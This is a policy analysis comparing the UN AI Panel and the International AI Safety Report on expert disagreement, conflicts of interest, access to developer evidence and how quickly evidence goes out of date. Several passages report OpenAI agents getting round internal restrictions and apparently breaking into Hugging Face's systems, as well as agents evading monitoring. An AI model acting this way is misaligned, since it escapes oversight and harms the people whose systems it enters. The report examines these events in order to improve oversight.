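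The words "some" and "others" wrongly suggest that two groups disagree. Hong and colleagues proposed both explanations and said that both could be true. The passage also overstates how wrong the forecasters were. They greatly overestimated how many people would finish, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval.

Adding the raw counts and the interval would improve any of the three and take one more sentence. All three also omit that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's estimate was 1.32 times the internet group's success rate, or about 87 successes per thousand attempts instead of 66. Whether 21 more is a small number depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

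### Disagreement that more data will not soon remove

A bigger trial would settle much of the uncertainty about novices. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take roughly 350 to 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. That would be expensive but possible. Disagreement about when AI will match human professionals is different, because people can accept the same data and still expect very different dates.

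The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting, at 2047. Both dates assume that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. The term here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

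The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that the time horizon of AI agents doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours for a model tested in March 2026. After seven doublings, it would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year. That would happen in the second half of 2028 at the AI Futures rate, or in the spring of 2030 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the slower rate in the Safety Report.

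The dispute about the rate changes the date by less than two years, but the Institute's median is about 20 years later. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about what a time horizon means. METR measures it mainly on software tasks, where AI has advanced fastest, while the Institute's definition depends on the last occupation to be automated. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research will expect the other occupations to follow quickly. A sceptic will point to work that no test measures, such as handling an angry client or judging which colleague to believe. Both could explain another two years of rising scores without changing their minds.

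The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect a date earlier than 2050, but it doesn't show how much earlier.

Economists disagree in a similar way. The UN Panel describes a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and other forecasters estimated American productivity growth under different assumptions about AI. Most of their disagreement remained when they all assumed the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology, so better measurements of AI models would not reduce the disagreement much.

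### Medians, distributions, scenarios and minority statements

An assessment can report expert disagreement as a single median, which is easy to quote but also easy to misread. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance of general intelligence by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts. A median can also be a date that no expert expects, as when half a panel expects 2030, the other half expects 2070, and the report gives the midpoint of 2050.

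A full distribution avoids both problems, and Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend one wherever authors can produce it. For AI, it should show both how far apart the experts are and how unsure each one is. Ten people who each give a range from 2028 to 2080 tell a government something different from ten who each confidently name a different year. Distributions take up space, and ministers will often still ask for a single number.

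Named scenarios are useful for planning. The UN Panel's economic forecasts include one in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others in which it raises GDP by 5% to 7%, and one in which full automation raises output about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. A finance ministry can work out what it would do in each case. But scenarios without probabilities look equally likely, and readers tend to settle on the middle one, whatever the evidence for it.

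A minority statement is the best way to keep an argument on record when the majority rejects it. It can name the dissenters, give their reasons and say what evidence would change their minds, all of which the phrase "some experts" leaves out. One dissenter may get as much attention as the 39 members who disagree, so the statement should say how many members support it. The Safety Report's rules already allow members of its advisory panel to record an objection, and the UN Panel could offer its members the same right.

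A distribution with the median marked seems the best way to report estimates of dates and quantities. When experts dispute what the evidence means, a distribution shows only that they disagree, and governments would learn more from a signed minority statement.

### Whether to put numbers on rare catastrophes

Governments prepare for unlikely disasters in proportion to how likely and how bad they are, so even a rough probability is useful. The IPCC's likelihood terms are too coarse for this. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so a risk of one in a hundred and a risk of one in a million get the same label, though the first is 10,000 times as likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe effects, and to give numbers when possible. If a report leaves the number out, readers may still supply their own, which will probably be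 too high.

The case against giving a number is that nobody has a sound method for producing one, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no trusted model to run. Under the same guidance, authors should not assign even a confidence level when they poorly understand the processes involved. In the biology trial, specialists and forecasters estimated the result of an eight-week experiment under known conditions, and their figure for the group with AI models was about five times too high. Estimates of a catastrophe decades away are unlikely to be better. However, researchers could measure that error only because the forecasters had given numbers.

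A combined estimate can also depend heavily on the method used to combine experts' answers. Suppose that nine experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, the average is 2.1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives about 0.17%. A safety measure that looks wasteful at 0.1% might be well worth funding at 2.1%, yet the difference comes entirely from one expert's estimate and the choice of method. A panel that published only the combined figure would hide this, and newspapers would quote the figure as the official risk.

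A panel would do better to break the catastrophe into steps. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. For loss of control, a panel could use data that researchers can collect to estimate how often agents evade monitoring and how often developers fail to stop them quickly. For the last step, in which an agent that nobody has stopped causes a disaster, the panel could publish each member's estimate and reasons without combining the estimates.

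## Independence from governments, donors and industry

Outsiders can influence an assessment by choosing its experts, funding it, supplying its staff or employing the people who write it. If a panel publishes each member's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, readers will want to know who employs that member. No public evidence shows that any of these ties has changed a finding by either AI body, but neither has published enough about them to rule this out.

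| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Secretary-General proposed 40 names and the General Assembly approved them | The UK chose the Chair, who appoints the writers |
| Who pays | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Mainly the British government |
| Who supplies the staff | UN offices and agencies | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila |
| Where the experts work | Universities, companies, civil society and public bodies | Universities, think tanks and research groups; companies comment on drafts |

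### Appointment and money

António Guterres promised that members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would be independent of "any government, company, or institution", according to Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel* (2026). They serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. The Panel states in its first report that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from a government or anyone else.

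That promise rules out taking orders, but members still have incentives. A member who hopes for a second term in 2029, or for promotion at a technology company, knows which conclusions would be unwelcome without being instructed.

If British ministers replaced Bengio as Chair of the Safety Report over an unwelcome finding, they would draw attention to that finding, and Bengio would still have his professorship and international reputation. A less eminent successor would be easier to pressure.

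Governments are partly responsible for the UN Panel's reliance on donors. Their resolution creating the panel asked Secretary-General Guterres to provide a secretariat "within existing resources". When a journalist told him at a press conference that there were no such resources, Guterres replied that he had no doubt he could find funding for a purpose of global interest.

The *Preliminary Report* thanks three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, for financial and in-kind contributions. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them, but does not give the amounts. As Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* pointed out in July 2026, naming donors is not the same as managing their influence, though the missing details are not evidence that donors have captured the Panel.

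The size of each donation matters because the Panel could lose a donor who covers 5% of its costs without much effect, but losing one who covers 60% could force it to close. Four of the 40 members are nationals of the three donor countries. But Canada, which has a co-chair, is not on the donor list, so there is no obvious link between donating and getting seats.

### Staff

The Panel's report lists 21 people who supported its work. Nine of them, including the technology envoy Amandeep Gill, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also raises the Panel's money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states had been unwilling to leave the secretariat to that office and wanted other UN bodies with AI expertise to take part.

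Three people from United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters, which should make it harder for UN officials to steer the wording. Nine others are rapporteurs from UN departments and agencies, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The report doesn't describe a similar arrangement for them. This may not matter much, because rapporteurs usually record discussions rather than write findings. But UNESCO promotes its own recommendation on AI ethics, and the Panel has to judge whether such instruments work.

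The Safety Report has a similar problem, because the British institute that supplies most of its named secretariat staff also produces some of the report's evidence, such as tests of whether models can copy themselves to new computers. In February 2025 the British government renamed the institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Bengio's team narrowed the scope of the next full edition of the report and left out bias, though nothing public shows that the secretariat prompted the change. Minutes of the scoping discussions would show who proposed it.

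Mila says several members of its community also contributed to the UN Panel's report, so the two bodies share some contributors. Mila receives government money, and its partners include technology companies.

### Where the members earn their living

Panel members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN press conference, so their income comes from elsewhere. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among their backgrounds. Members include Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI.

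In September 2026, on the day the Panel published its brief on loss of control, Barral told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Ressa and Bengio also criticised alarmist language at the same event. Barral might well have said the same if she worked at a university, but people who distrust Google have a reason to discount the remark coming from her.

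Panel members who work at universities can still have outside ties. IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, described several appointees as its research partners, including Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who leads an AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda. Such funding supports research on countries that most AI researchers neglect, so a rule excluding everyone who receives government money would make the Panel worse.

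Bengio's ties matter most because he leads both assessments. He is Co-President of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and does not act as an agent. Its first backers, who gave about $30 million, included the investor Jaan Tallinn, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested in that round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. The donations to LawZero don't in themselves give Bengio a personal stake in Anthropic or OpenAI.

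LawZero gives Bengio a professional interest in the findings. Its case for funding grows stronger as AI agents look more dangerous, and both assessments have to judge how dangerous those agents are. He was warning about such systems well before he founded LawZero, so his beliefs probably led to the organisation rather than the other way round. But each report should declare the interest, which would take a few lines, so that readers do not have to work this out for themselves.

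### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation of the UN Panel's donors. Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The headline also names OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is unclear from that one quoted word whether the UN conceded that a member or donor has a conflict, that one could arise, or that the UN has a procedure for dealing with conflicts. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the acknowledgement or published a reply from the Panel or its donors.

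Part of the allegation can be checked without relying on Byline Times. The Guardian, which also receives Omidyar money, disclosed the Omidyar Network's 2024 announcement that it had bought shares in Anthropic. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) and the Daily Caller News Foundation both quote the disclosure. Both are partisan American outlets and appear to have published the same story, so they count as one source, but they are quoting the Guardian's own statement. In that statement, the Guardian doesn't give the size of the holding or say which part of the network owns it.

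The Omidyar Network also invested in Rappler, the news site Ressa runs, in 2015 and gave its holding to Rappler's managers in 2018. LawZero's early donors had links to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not on the Panel's donor list.

The public record supports the claim that one of the Panel's donors has a financial interest in a company the Panel assesses. It does not show that the donor asked for anything or that a member changed a finding to please it. The brief on the Hugging Face break-in identified security failures at OpenAI, and Bengio said the incident raised "serious questions" about how developers train AI agents, according to the Hindustan Times. This is some evidence that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI didn't soften the brief. It is weaker evidence about the influence of Anthropic's shareholders, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, although questions about training apply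 to both companies.

### How the IPCC handles conflicts of interest

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors when the InterAcademy Council reviewed its procedures in 2010. Critics had questioned the outside roles of its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, who advised banks and energy companies. The auditors KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally, but the review still recommended a strict policy, and governments adopted one in 2011.

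The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict as any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Office-holders, authors, review editors and technical staff declare their interests on a standard form before they are appointed, and report any changes later. If IPCC officials find a conflict that the person cannot resolve, they normally exclude that person. They can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but must then disclose the conflict publicly and give their reasons. The forms stay confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the officials' judgement of them.

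The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not treat a strong opinion as a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing authors who disagree. Distinguishing opinions from interests in this way would also help the UN Panel. In an interview in Oslo, Ressa urged citizens to campaign for laws limiting AI, which the Panel itself is not allowed to recommend. TimesLIVE's *Limit AI now or humanity will lose its agency* (2026) reports that she also called for communication platforms outside the control of Big Tech and described one that Rappler had launched. Her support for regulation is an opinion, but Rappler's platform could be a conflict of interest if she drafted findings about its competitors.

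Experts also have an interest in their own research. In May 2011 the IPCC announced that renewable sources could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. A Greenpeace employee had helped write the scenario behind that figure and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The *Preliminary Report* also cites work by one of its own members, Sonia Livingstone, on children's rights. Panels recruit people for their relevant research, so they are bound to draw on some of their members' work, but another member should judge how strong that work is.

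Governments set the conflict-of-interest rules at the IPCC and the biodiversity platform IPBES, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, but the UN Panel writes its own. A UN official told reporters that the resolution requires safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Panel's home page links to members' biographies but not to a register of their interests. The Safety Report also appears to have no public register for its Chair, writers and advisers.

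The Council on Foreign Relations discloses at the top of its article that the author, Tony Oweke, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Both AI bodies could easily make similar disclosures about their experts.

### Whether company scientists should take part

Supporters of including company scientists argue that few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and that a panel without that experience will misunderstand how the systems work. The ozone panels include industry engineers for a similar reason. Critics reply that readers will distrust any reassuring finding that a company employee helped write, even a correct one. The cancer agency IARC therefore bars scientists with conflicts of interest from drafting and voting.

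The argument from expertise is weaker than it first appears. Barral serves in a personal capacity, but she presumably still has to keep the secrets of her employer, Google DeepMind. The Panel gets her general understanding of how AI systems work, which is valuable, but not the company's unpublished results. People outside the companies can also be very good at evaluating models, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed.

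Companies have other ways to be heard at the UN. Common Dreams reports that the International Telecommunication Union has convened a separate commission whose members include Amazon's chief executive. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame.

A compromise proposed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would bar people with direct ties to industry or government from the central expert committee. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties, and companies could give their views through an advisory council. This would limit the number of company scientists, but their influence also depends on the voting rule. If the UN Panel required unanimity, either Barral or Tadesse could block a sentence alone, but if 32 votes were enough to approve it, they would need seven other members to join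 them.

A recusal rule would show how much expertise the Panel would lose by excluding company scientists from drafting. Members who work for AI companies would not draft findings about their employers or their employers' competitors, but they would check the finished draft for factual errors. The other members would verify each correction and publish the list. If the corrections changed few conclusions, the Panel could keep these members out of drafting without losing much expertise. If they exposed serious mistakes, the case for letting company scientists draft would be much stronger.

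To measure how much trust is lost when company scientists draft findings, the Panel would have to disclose every drafter's interests, including employers, shares, research grants and free access to computing. Researchers could then show the same finding to officials from many countries, telling some of them that a drafter worked for an AI company and others that none did. If the first group was much less willing to rely on the finding, that would support excluding company scientists from drafting. If the difference was small, disclosure would probably be enough. Until somebody runs these tests, IARC's rule seems the safer choice for findings about frontier AI, because company scientists could still supply information and correct errors.

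The Safety Report already limits companies to reviewing it, but readers can't see what the 18 companies that commented on the 2026 edition asked for. Publishing their comments and the writers' replies would show whether the changes they obtained mostly corrected facts or softened the wording about their own products.

Declarations are useful only if outsiders can check them. UN Watch (2026), an advocacy group that often criticises the UN, compared the yearly funding disclosures of UN human rights experts with tax filings and grant records. It identified about $88 million in support and claims that the experts' disclosures left out $11.8 million. These figures are the group's own and don't concern the AI Panel, but UN Watch could make the comparison only because the experts have to file disclosures. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so the size of the Omidyar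 contribution should eventually become public. The UN could publish it now, along with the other donors' contributions and any conditions attached.

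## Access to company evidence and speed of publication

Even experts with no ties to AI companies depend on what those companies tell them. Developers run most of the tests on frontier models, hold the records of how people use them, and decide how much to publish. An assessment may therefore lack evidence that a developer already has. It will also lack any evidence that appears after the writers finish, and in this field a lot can appear within months.

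### What developers know and assessors don't

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the first problem information asymmetry. Developers can inspect their own systems and largely design the safety tests themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the independent checks on drugs and aircraft, so the Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for this, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

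A medicines regulator can refuse to license a drug until the manufacturer hands over its trial data, and air accident investigators have a legal right to the flight recorder. Neither AI body appears to have a similar power. The UN Panel's mandate covers only existing research, and a General Assembly resolution could not bind a private company anyway. The summit statement behind the Safety Report is an even weaker basis for requiring companies to share evidence.

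Assessors work mainly from the sources in this table. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

| Source | What assessors can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Results of the developer's own tests | Tests the developer left out, and models it uses only internally |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Measurements by people who don't work for the developer | Anything the developer did not let them test or publish |
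| Incident reports | What a system did in real use | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |
| Disclosures required by law | The same minimum from every developer the law covers | Details that go to a regulator in confidence |
| Developers' usage figures | How many people use a product, and sometimes for what | The underlying records, and figures that match other companies' |

None of these sources gives assessors access to the model itself. Researchers can look for dishonesty in a model by training a second program on its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The Panel notes that outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

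Even the number of people who use AI is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues reported at least 700 million a week in February 2026, and the Panel reported over a billion that July. Adoption may have grown that quickly, but no company publishes a comparable total across products, so outsiders can't tell how many people are counted twice because they use two chatbots.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Agents had been getting round restrictions inside OpenAI since May. If they had never reached another company's systems, outsiders might not have heard about this.

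The incidents that companies disclose are not a fair sample. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question the Panel's choice of incident for its first brief. They argue that AI companies present their own failures of testing and oversight as startling machine behaviour, which helps to hype the models. If they are right, companies have reason to publicise some alarming results and hide others, so an assessor can't assume that disclosures are biased in only one direction.

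Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel interpreted what the agents wrote while they worked. The Panel suggested that some agents willingly risked getting no reward to benefit the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that such text shows only which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should infer an intention from it. This is a fair warning, though an agent's messages may still help predict what it will do next. More transcripts would not settle the matter, because researchers would have to test whether the agents behaved differently when rerun with different rewards or without the messages. They would need OpenAI's cooperation to do this.

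### From a company's test to a UN report

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and announced a project in which selected organisations would use the model to find flaws in important software. The public could not use it. Twelve weeks later, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted a long box to these results. The box cites Anthropic's announcement and a Mozilla blog post, but most of the individual findings have no reference beside them.

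Outsiders could have checked some of the findings more easily than others:

- The model found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty FFmpeg code 5 million times without noticing anything. Both programs' code is public, so any competent programmer could read the repairs and confirm that the flaws were real and how old they were. The code would not show whether the model had worked without human help or how many false alarms it had raised.
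- Starting from publicly known flaws in Linux, a model wrote programs that reliably gave an ordinary user full control of a computer. A security researcher could test these programs, but only with a copy, and sharing copies is dangerous while many computers remain unrepaired.
- Mozilla reported the jump in Firefox security fixes itself, so a second organisation stands behind that number. However, a monthly total doesn't by itself show how many of the flaws the model found or how serious they were.
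- On CyberGym, an academic test with 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw, the score was 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation of models. An outside evaluator with access to the model could have rerun the test.

The last check was feasible before July because METR had tested an early version of the same model in March. Nothing in the *Preliminary Report* suggests that anyone had repeated the CyberGym test for the Panel. The Panel was not responsible for repeating it, but could have told readers which results only the developer had confirmed.

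The box also contains a mistake that the Panel could have caught without access to company evidence. The Panel calls the change at Firefox a 1,000% surge, but a rise from 20–30 fixes a month to 423 is an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%.

Elsewhere in the report, the Panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The figure comes from a blog post by Google's chief executive and describes only Google, but a reader would have to look up the reference to find that out.

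### Ways to get better access

A few assessors could read a company's records in confidence and publish only their conclusions. Readers would have to take those conclusions on trust, as they did when the European Food Safety Authority used manufacturers' unpublished studies of glyphosate. Confidential access would be especially awkward for the UN Panel, because American companies are unlikely to show details of unfixed software flaws to a body that includes Chinese and Russian members and people who work for their competitors.

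A small trial would show whether confidential access is worth the trouble. For one brief, a few Panel members could write down their conclusions from public evidence, then read one company's records and report how many conclusions they had changed. The Panel could stop worrying about this kind of access if they had changed hardly any, but if they had changed most of them, governments would know that they had been relying on a partial account.

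Government institutes already have some of the access that assessors lack. The Safety Report uses test results from the UK AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart has agreements to evaluate models from five developers before release. As Pouget and colleagues suggested, an institute could remove commercial secrets from the data and pass on the rest. Unlike an unpaid panel, it also has staff who can rerun a test. But assessors would then depend on a government as well as a company, and governments have their own reasons to withhold results. Much of the research on AI and biological weapons, for example, is classified.

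Laws that require reporting would make assessments less dependent on companies' goodwill. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. The EU has postponed its rules for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), which will probably delay the reports too. A California law in effect since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The state keeps the individual reports confidential, so an assessment could use the anonymised summaries that the state is to produce from 2027 but could not check them.

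Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Tucker and colleagues want governments to put more weight on corporate liability, though their reason is that it gives governments grounds to act without settling the argument about catastrophic risk. The Panel's passage on chatbots and suicide already relies on court cases and testimony to the US Congress. But lawsuits are slow, and most concern harm that has already happened.

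In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see new models before any other outsider, including models that the company never releases. They could fill many of the gaps in the table above if they can publish unwelcome results and answer an assessment team's questions, but assessors will gain little if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can veto what they publish. Either company could also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause development.

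For the next round of reports, embedded evaluators and government institutes are the most realistic routes to company evidence, because both could build on arrangements that exist or that companies have promised. In the longer term, the weakness of voluntary access is that a company with bad results has the most reason to refuse it, and only a legal duty would fix that.

### How old the evidence gets

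Better access would help less if the results reached governments a year late. The table shows how long each kind of publication takes and how old its evidence is when the next one replaces it.

| Publication | Newest evidence | Published | Gap | Age of evidence when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment | 31 January 2021 | August 2021 | About 6 months | Probably 7 years or more |
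| Safety Report, first full edition | 5 December 2024 | Late January 2025 | 8 weeks | 14 months |
| Safety Report, first Key Update | August 2025 or later | 15 October 2025 | At most 11 weeks | About 6 months |
| UN Panel, *Preliminary Report* | 1 June 2026 or later | 1 July 2026 | At most 1 month | About 11 months |
| UN Panel, brief on agents | 26 August 2026 or later | 21 September 2026 | Under 4 weeks | Depends on updates |

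The Panel launched its report at a press conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The 11-month figure is based on the assumption that the next annual report will arrive in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. beSpacific's *UN*, a blog post about the report, gives that date for the Dialogue.

The Panel's gap of a month makes its evidence look more recent than it is. The reference list includes a news story from 1 June, but much of the material is older. The Panel cites the 8 May version of METR's page on time horizons, which already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but the highest label on the Panel's own chart of time horizons is four hours. The Panel adapted that chart from a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the chart's data ended in December 2025.

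According to the Panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. This rate can be used to estimate how outdated such delays make a text. If a text's evidence is *t* months old and the doubling time is *d* months, current systems can complete tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as the text reports.

A government that relied on the first full edition of the Safety Report until the second came out was by then using evidence that was 14 months old. At a doubling time of seven months, that is two doublings, or a factor of 4. At a doubling time of four months, it is three and a half doublings, or a factor of about 11. The table repeats this calculation for evidence of other ages and adds a column for the rate on the Panel's chart since October 2024, one doubling every 4.6 months.

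| Text and moment | Age of evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preliminary Report*, on publication | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| First full Safety Report, when the first Key Update appeared | 10 months | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| *Preliminary Report*, when its successor is due | 11 months | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| First full Safety Report, when the second replaced it | 14 months | 4.0 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

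The faster rates are probably the better guide to recent years. In October 2025, the Safety Report's team reported that the 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which means it doubled about every 4.4 months.

For an IPCC volume in its seventh year, the formula gives a factor of over 4,000 even at the slowest rate. That number is unreliable because no one knows whether the trend will last that long, but it is still a good reason not to use the IPCC's timetable for frontier AI.

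The factor describes only the length of tasks. An agent that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous or useful. Findings about how pupils learn or whom firms hire also go out of date more slowly, so a yearly report falls behind less on some subjects than on others.

Shorter reports between editions reduce the lag. The Safety Report's team introduced Key Updates because the field was evolving too quickly for a single annual report, according to a press release from the Chair's office for the International AI Safety Report (2025). The first Key Update cut the longest wait from 14 months to about 10. With a doubling time of 4.6 months, this reduced the worst lag from a factor of about 8 to 4.5.

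The first two Key Updates would have achieved more if they had been better spaced. They came out on 15 October and 25 November, less than six weeks apart and only a few months before the next full edition. Nothing came out between February and September 2025, while the January text was going out of date. An update every four months that took two months to write would keep the evidence on capabilities less than about six months old, and the factor near 2.5.

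The Panel can issue a thematic brief soon after an event that governments want explained. But a brief on a break-in, for example, doesn't update the Panel's figures on languages, jobs or test scores, which will stay the same until the next annual report unless the Panel chooses to revise them sooner.

A report can help readers correct for its age by giving a rate of change as well as the latest score. The Panel's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests on one scale, shows the best score rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would reach 166.6 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A reader who used the rate would have been within a point of the new score, instead of 17 points too low from assuming that 150 was still current. One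 success doesn't show that the rate will hold, and readers should trust it less with each month that passes.

### What speed costs

Cutting outside review is the quickest way to shorten a report's schedule. The IPCC and the Safety Report's team send their drafts to outside reviewers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes three months of meetings among its own members but no outside review, and says that its preliminary report prepares for wider consultation with external experts. An outside economist might well have caught the Panel's mistake about productivity growth.

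Faster assessments also rely more on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The Panel cites 17 works in its section on how hard AI is to measure. It lists nine as preprints, not counting the Safety Report, and four as journal or conference papers. Two of the nine describe work by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some preprints are excellent, and in a field this young, a panel that excluded them would have little evidence about current models. But the Panel doesn't indicate in the text which findings have been peer reviewed.

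Reliance on company claims is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because usually only the developer has the newest evidence. Outside evaluators need time to get access and run their own tests. Waiting for them will make a panel's report more reliable but less current, while publishing sooner means the panel will sometimes repeat a marketing claim. The panel could reduce the damage by dating each important figure and stating whether it came from the developer alone, was confirmed by an outside evaluator, or can be checked by anyone using public data. This would add a few words per figure without delaying the report by months.

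Review can also continue after publication. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to list earlier versions of its brief on agents below the current one, so readers can compare them. Tucker and colleagues published their criticism 15 days after the brief came out, early enough for the Panel to answer it in the next version. Continued review works only if people hear about corrections. An official who downloaded the first version in September is unlikely to check for a later one, so the Panel should announce any change that affects a conclusion.

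A report on what AI systems can do loses so much value if it is delayed by a year that some errors are worth risking, provided somebody corrects them quickly. Explanations of why the systems behave as they do are less urgent. The dispute over what the agents' messages mean will not go out of date in a month, so the Panel would have lost little by first sending that part of its brief to a few sceptical specialists.

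## What the assessments should cover, and whether two bodies are needed

A team that has to publish quickly can examine only a limited number of subjects properly, and people disagree about which ones matter most. Some want international assessment to concentrate on severe risks from the most capable systems. Others would give equal space to harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, sexual abuse imagery and surveillance. A third group also wants assessments to cover the benefits of AI, especially those for poorer countries. The Safety Report moved towards the first view in 2026, while the UN Panel's mandate requires something close to the third.

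### Three views of scope

In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio argues for focusing on the frontier, where high uncertainty can make rigorous analysis especially valuable. His case is stronger because other institutions already deal with many of the more familiar harms. Discrimination is illegal in most countries, and one study cited by the UN Panel drew on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. No court or regulator has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues add that people who care mainly about AI's benefits should also want its risks assessed, because misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

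Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, puts more weight on present harms. At the July launch, transcribed in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, she said of AI's dangers that "they are happening now". The *Preliminary Report* cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Its reference list mentions at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition, nearly all of them of Black people. Recognising these harms does not require a forecast, and if an official assessment leaves them out, a minister may conclude that they matter less.

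The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. Police facial recognition and programs that score loan applicants are usually built for one task, so adding them would take more than an extra chapter. The writers would also have to widen their definition of the technology.

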